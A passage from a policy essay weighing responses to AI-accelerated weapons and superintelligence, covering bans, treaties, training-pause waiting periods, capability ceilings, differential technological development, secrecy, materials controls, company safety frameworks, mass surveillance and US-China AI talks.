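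He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Engineers could also build replicators that carry no instructions and have to fetch them from a secure central server, so switching off the server would stop the copying. This safeguard would not work for germs, because living cells carry their own instructions.

Kurzweil was somewhat reassured by the limited harm from computer viruses, which he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computer networks. He expected a much stronger response to anything that could kill people. The comparison with computer viruses is the weakest part of his reply, because a software repair can reach millions of computers in a day and a vaccine cannot reach people that fast. Low average harm is also weak evidence about the worst case.

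His point about driving research underground is better, but it applies only to work small enough to hide. Bostrom thought bans would be hardest to enforce on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large facilities. The largest AI models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so a ban on training them would be easier to enforce than a ban on gene editing.

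It might not stay easy. If AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year, as in Tadepalli's example, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). A lasting ban would therefore have to cover research on better algorithms too, and much of that research needs only a few computers.

### Treaties and bans

Iklé thought no treaty could stop a superhuman intelligence. He gives three reasons in the interview published by Columbia University Press. Eleven American presidents had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and even when the United States had a monopoly it could not reach an agreement with Stalin. Business and medicine push the research forward. And nobody could verify or enforce an agreement to stop the research.

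The nuclear record is better than Iklé suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Still, a treaty that holds back most countries is enough only if a few violators can't do irreparable harm, and with superintelligence a single violator might. Iklé's third reason depends on what inspectors have to find. He was thinking of a merger of brain science and computing that ordinary laboratories might achieve, and data centres are much easier to see than work in such laboratories.

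US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine, which opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine mainly objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

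A narrower ban would still have to define self-improvement, which comes in degrees. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes Amodei on this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). At one end, companies have for years used AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Banning the existing uses would outlaw ordinary engineering, but a ban on only the fully automated process might be easy to evade, since a company could keep one employee to approve each step.

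### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants companies to go more slowly. He proposes a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

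Anthropic has taken two smaller steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models.

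Because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The waiting periods would cause a longer delay, at least if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

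| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | not given |

Even these delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures come from one model of AI progress and are very uncertain.

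*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks is a large part of one company's lead, but giving up that time hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

Critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic tries to lead by example while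 racing to stay ahead, which encourages its competitors to race too.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks safety will take many years to work out, and the American lead is much shorter than that. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would restart the research, but go as slowly as possible without losing.

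Some people in the AI industry accept part of this reasoning. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It notes that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

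Delaying a new weapon protects people only if someone uses the time. In the earlier example, factories could not supply a defence until five years after the weapon arrived, and the chance of an attack during those five years was 45 per cent. If a government used a two-month delay to start building the defence early, that chance would fall to 44 per cent. If it did nothing, the same danger would begin two months later.

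### A ceiling on machine ability

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the day Amodei's essay appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman fear that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

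In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a limit that can rise may still hold a company back for years. But such a limit would restrain nobody if companies judged their own safeguards.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word (or piece of a word), the model gives a probability p to the one that actually comes next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p over a long text, and

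perplexity = e^L.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and that it would be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. This is a serious weakness if the worry is about weapons, because a model could get much better at scientific problems without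 getting closer to the limit.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking three other things: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and what a company uses its chips for. These are more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion, but outsiders would have to trust the company's numbers. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check them from inside the company, though it cut most of the best evidence from METR's published assessment.

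OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* adds the goal of finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". The two goals are compatible only as long as those people can follow what the automated researcher is doing.

### Defences first

If faster research can't be stopped, people might be able to choose what it produces first. Bostrom calls this "differential technological development". Governments and funders would hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In biology this would mean more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and less on anything that could serve as a weapon. In nanotechnology it would mean having defences in place before many countries can build self-replicating machines.

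The same research can serve both attack and defence. Work on pest control produced the deadlier mouse virus, which killed half of the vaccinated mice. A system that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Bostrom's principle works better for things that are hard to misuse, such as masks, air filters and spare electrical transformers.

It is also hard to prepare for a weapon nobody has thought of, but broad protection sometimes helps against dangers its designers did not expect. Post-quantum cryptography, for example, turned out to be useful against AI too. Masks and filters could likewise protect people from an airborne disease that nobody has yet imagined.

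Bostrom would go further in an emergency. If a laboratory built the first general assembler before anyone had a defence against replicators, he would want a coalition of states to restrict assemblers until a defence was ready, and to use force against any country that refused. He suggests compensating the people of that country afterwards. This is the most troubling part of his plan, because governments would be starting a war based on a technical forecast. Governments have been wrong even about kinds of weapons that already existed. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that it did not have.

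### Secrets and materials

Keeping discoveries secret would also slow weapons development, and physicists tried this before the atomic bomb. In early 1939 Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish results that might lead to a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered.

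Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

Modern biology is more open. Bostrom notes that the mouse virus study quickly appeared in the scientific literature, and he doubts that anyone could contain such findings. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of how researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. A few months later the board dropped this request for revised versions of the papers, and the journals printed both in full. AI will probably make secrecy less useful, because a model may rediscover what a journal leaves out.

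Controls on materials are more robust, because even the best design for a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium. Inspectors can track these materials without knowing how clever the designer is. The equivalent in biology is to require every company that sells DNA to check its customers and orders, though benchtop machines that make DNA could weaken this control. For malicious software, computers are the only comparable thing to restrict.

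### What the companies test for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework listing abilities that call for stronger safeguards. The table summarises the main levels in the 2025 versions.

| Company | Self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower level: helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Higher level: fully automates AI research, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Lower level: helps people with basic training make known threats. Higher level: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
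| Anthropic | Lower level: does all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely. Higher level: dramatically speeds up AI progress | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Higher level: substantially helps a state programme of moderate means, for example by designing new weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Lower level: speeds up AI progress substantially beyond its past rate. Higher level: replaces any team of AI researchers at Google for about the same cost | Gives people with few resources substantial help towards an attack that causes mass casualties |

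The columns roughly match the two halves of Matheny's sentence, machines that improve themselves and weapons that exceed normal human ingenuity, but the weapons column matches less well. Its lower levels concern unskilled people who want to make something experts already know how to make, which was Joy's fear. Only the higher levels at OpenAI and Anthropic mention new weapons, and even those would belong to existing categories.

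The levels closest to Matheny's claim are the hardest to test. An evaluator can check a model's advice about a known disease against what experts know, but testing a model's design for a new disease would mean making it, which no responsible laboratory would do. The frameworks also treat self-improvement and weapons separately, although a system that crossed the self-improvement threshold might cross the weapons threshold soon afterwards, perhaps before anyone had repeated the tests.

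The roughly twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic is well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard. But it shows that companies will soon have to apply these levels to real cases, and they can change the rules first. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported.

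### Watching everyone

The remaining proposals assume that somebody will have the weapon, and they aim to prevent its use. Moral enhancement would reduce the number of people willing to use it. In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom considers catching those who are willing before they act.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers would examine the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could send the police. He does not recommend building this now. He argues that if weapons as easy to make as his "easy nukes" ever appeared, ordinary policing would fail, and a society that could not watch everyone might not survive.

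Most of the people such a system flagged would be innocent. Suppose that 80 of the world's 8 billion people want to commit mass murder, and that the system flags all of them, along with one innocent person in every 100,000. It would flag about 80,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. The world's police could probably investigate 80,000 people. How tolerable the investigations were would depend on the government, and a frightened one might lock up everyone flagged.

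The main objection is that such a system could enable tyranny. If it can find 80 would-be murderers, it can also find every dissident, and a dictator who controlled it might be impossible to remove. By Bostrom's own definition, a permanent tyranny could count as an existential disaster even if it killed nobody. Bostrom recognises this danger and suggests safeguards, such as blurring faces until an officer has a reason to look, but a government could turn the blurring off.

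Joy and Kurzweil both accepted some loss of privacy for the same reason. A narrower system would monitor dangerous activities rather than people, by tracking sales of laboratory equipment and unusual requests to AI models. It would miss anyone who ran an AI model on their own computers, so its value depends partly on which models developers let people download. It also wouldn't restrain governments, and Bostrom thinks doing so would require much stronger global governance.

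### Talks between governments

Global governance is much weaker than that. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei praises this channel in a footnote. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this.

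A hotline is a modest step, but it could help prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI system accidentally caused a blackout in China, a quick and believable explanation might stop Chinese leaders from treating it as an attack. A hotline would not help against a deliberate attack, and neither government has promised to give up any weapon or slow its research.

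The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader but weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it. Shared alerts could still help a small country that would otherwise be the last to hear about a new kind of attack.

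### If machines only bring weapons sooner

The value of these proposals changes if only the weak claim is true, which is that smarter machines would speed up the invention of weapons people would have developed anyway.

A ceiling on how far AI may surpass people would do little to address the weak claim, which requires only very large numbers of AI researchers as good as today's experts. OpenAI's limits would allow those. A limit on computing power would reduce their number, and Lifland prefers to cap the chips that companies use for AI research. But that cap would not cover weapons research, so a government with expert-level AI could stop improving it and use all its chips to work on missiles.

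Giving up AI for good would prevent a weapon that only a superhuman mind could invent, but it would only delay one that people would otherwise have invented themselves in, say, 2090. That delay could still save many lives, though people would also wait longer for medicines that AI might have discovered.

Under the weak claim, the danger comes from having too little time, so delays remain useful. Building defences first also remains useful, and becomes easier, because people have a better chance of foreseeing and preparing for a weapon they would eventually have invented themselves. Tests of whether AI helps with known biological threats, controls on plutonium and checks on DNA orders keep their value too, since they don't depend on the attacker having a new idea. Secrecy could provide a few years, but somebody would have to use them to make the vaccine or repair the software.

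The case for surveillance does not depend on machine intelligence. If ordinary scientists will eventually discover a weapon that is easy to make, governments will face the choice Bostrom describes even if they ban AI. AI would give them less time to design a surveillance system controlled by courts and elected officials, and a government that builds one in a panic is less likely to include those controls.
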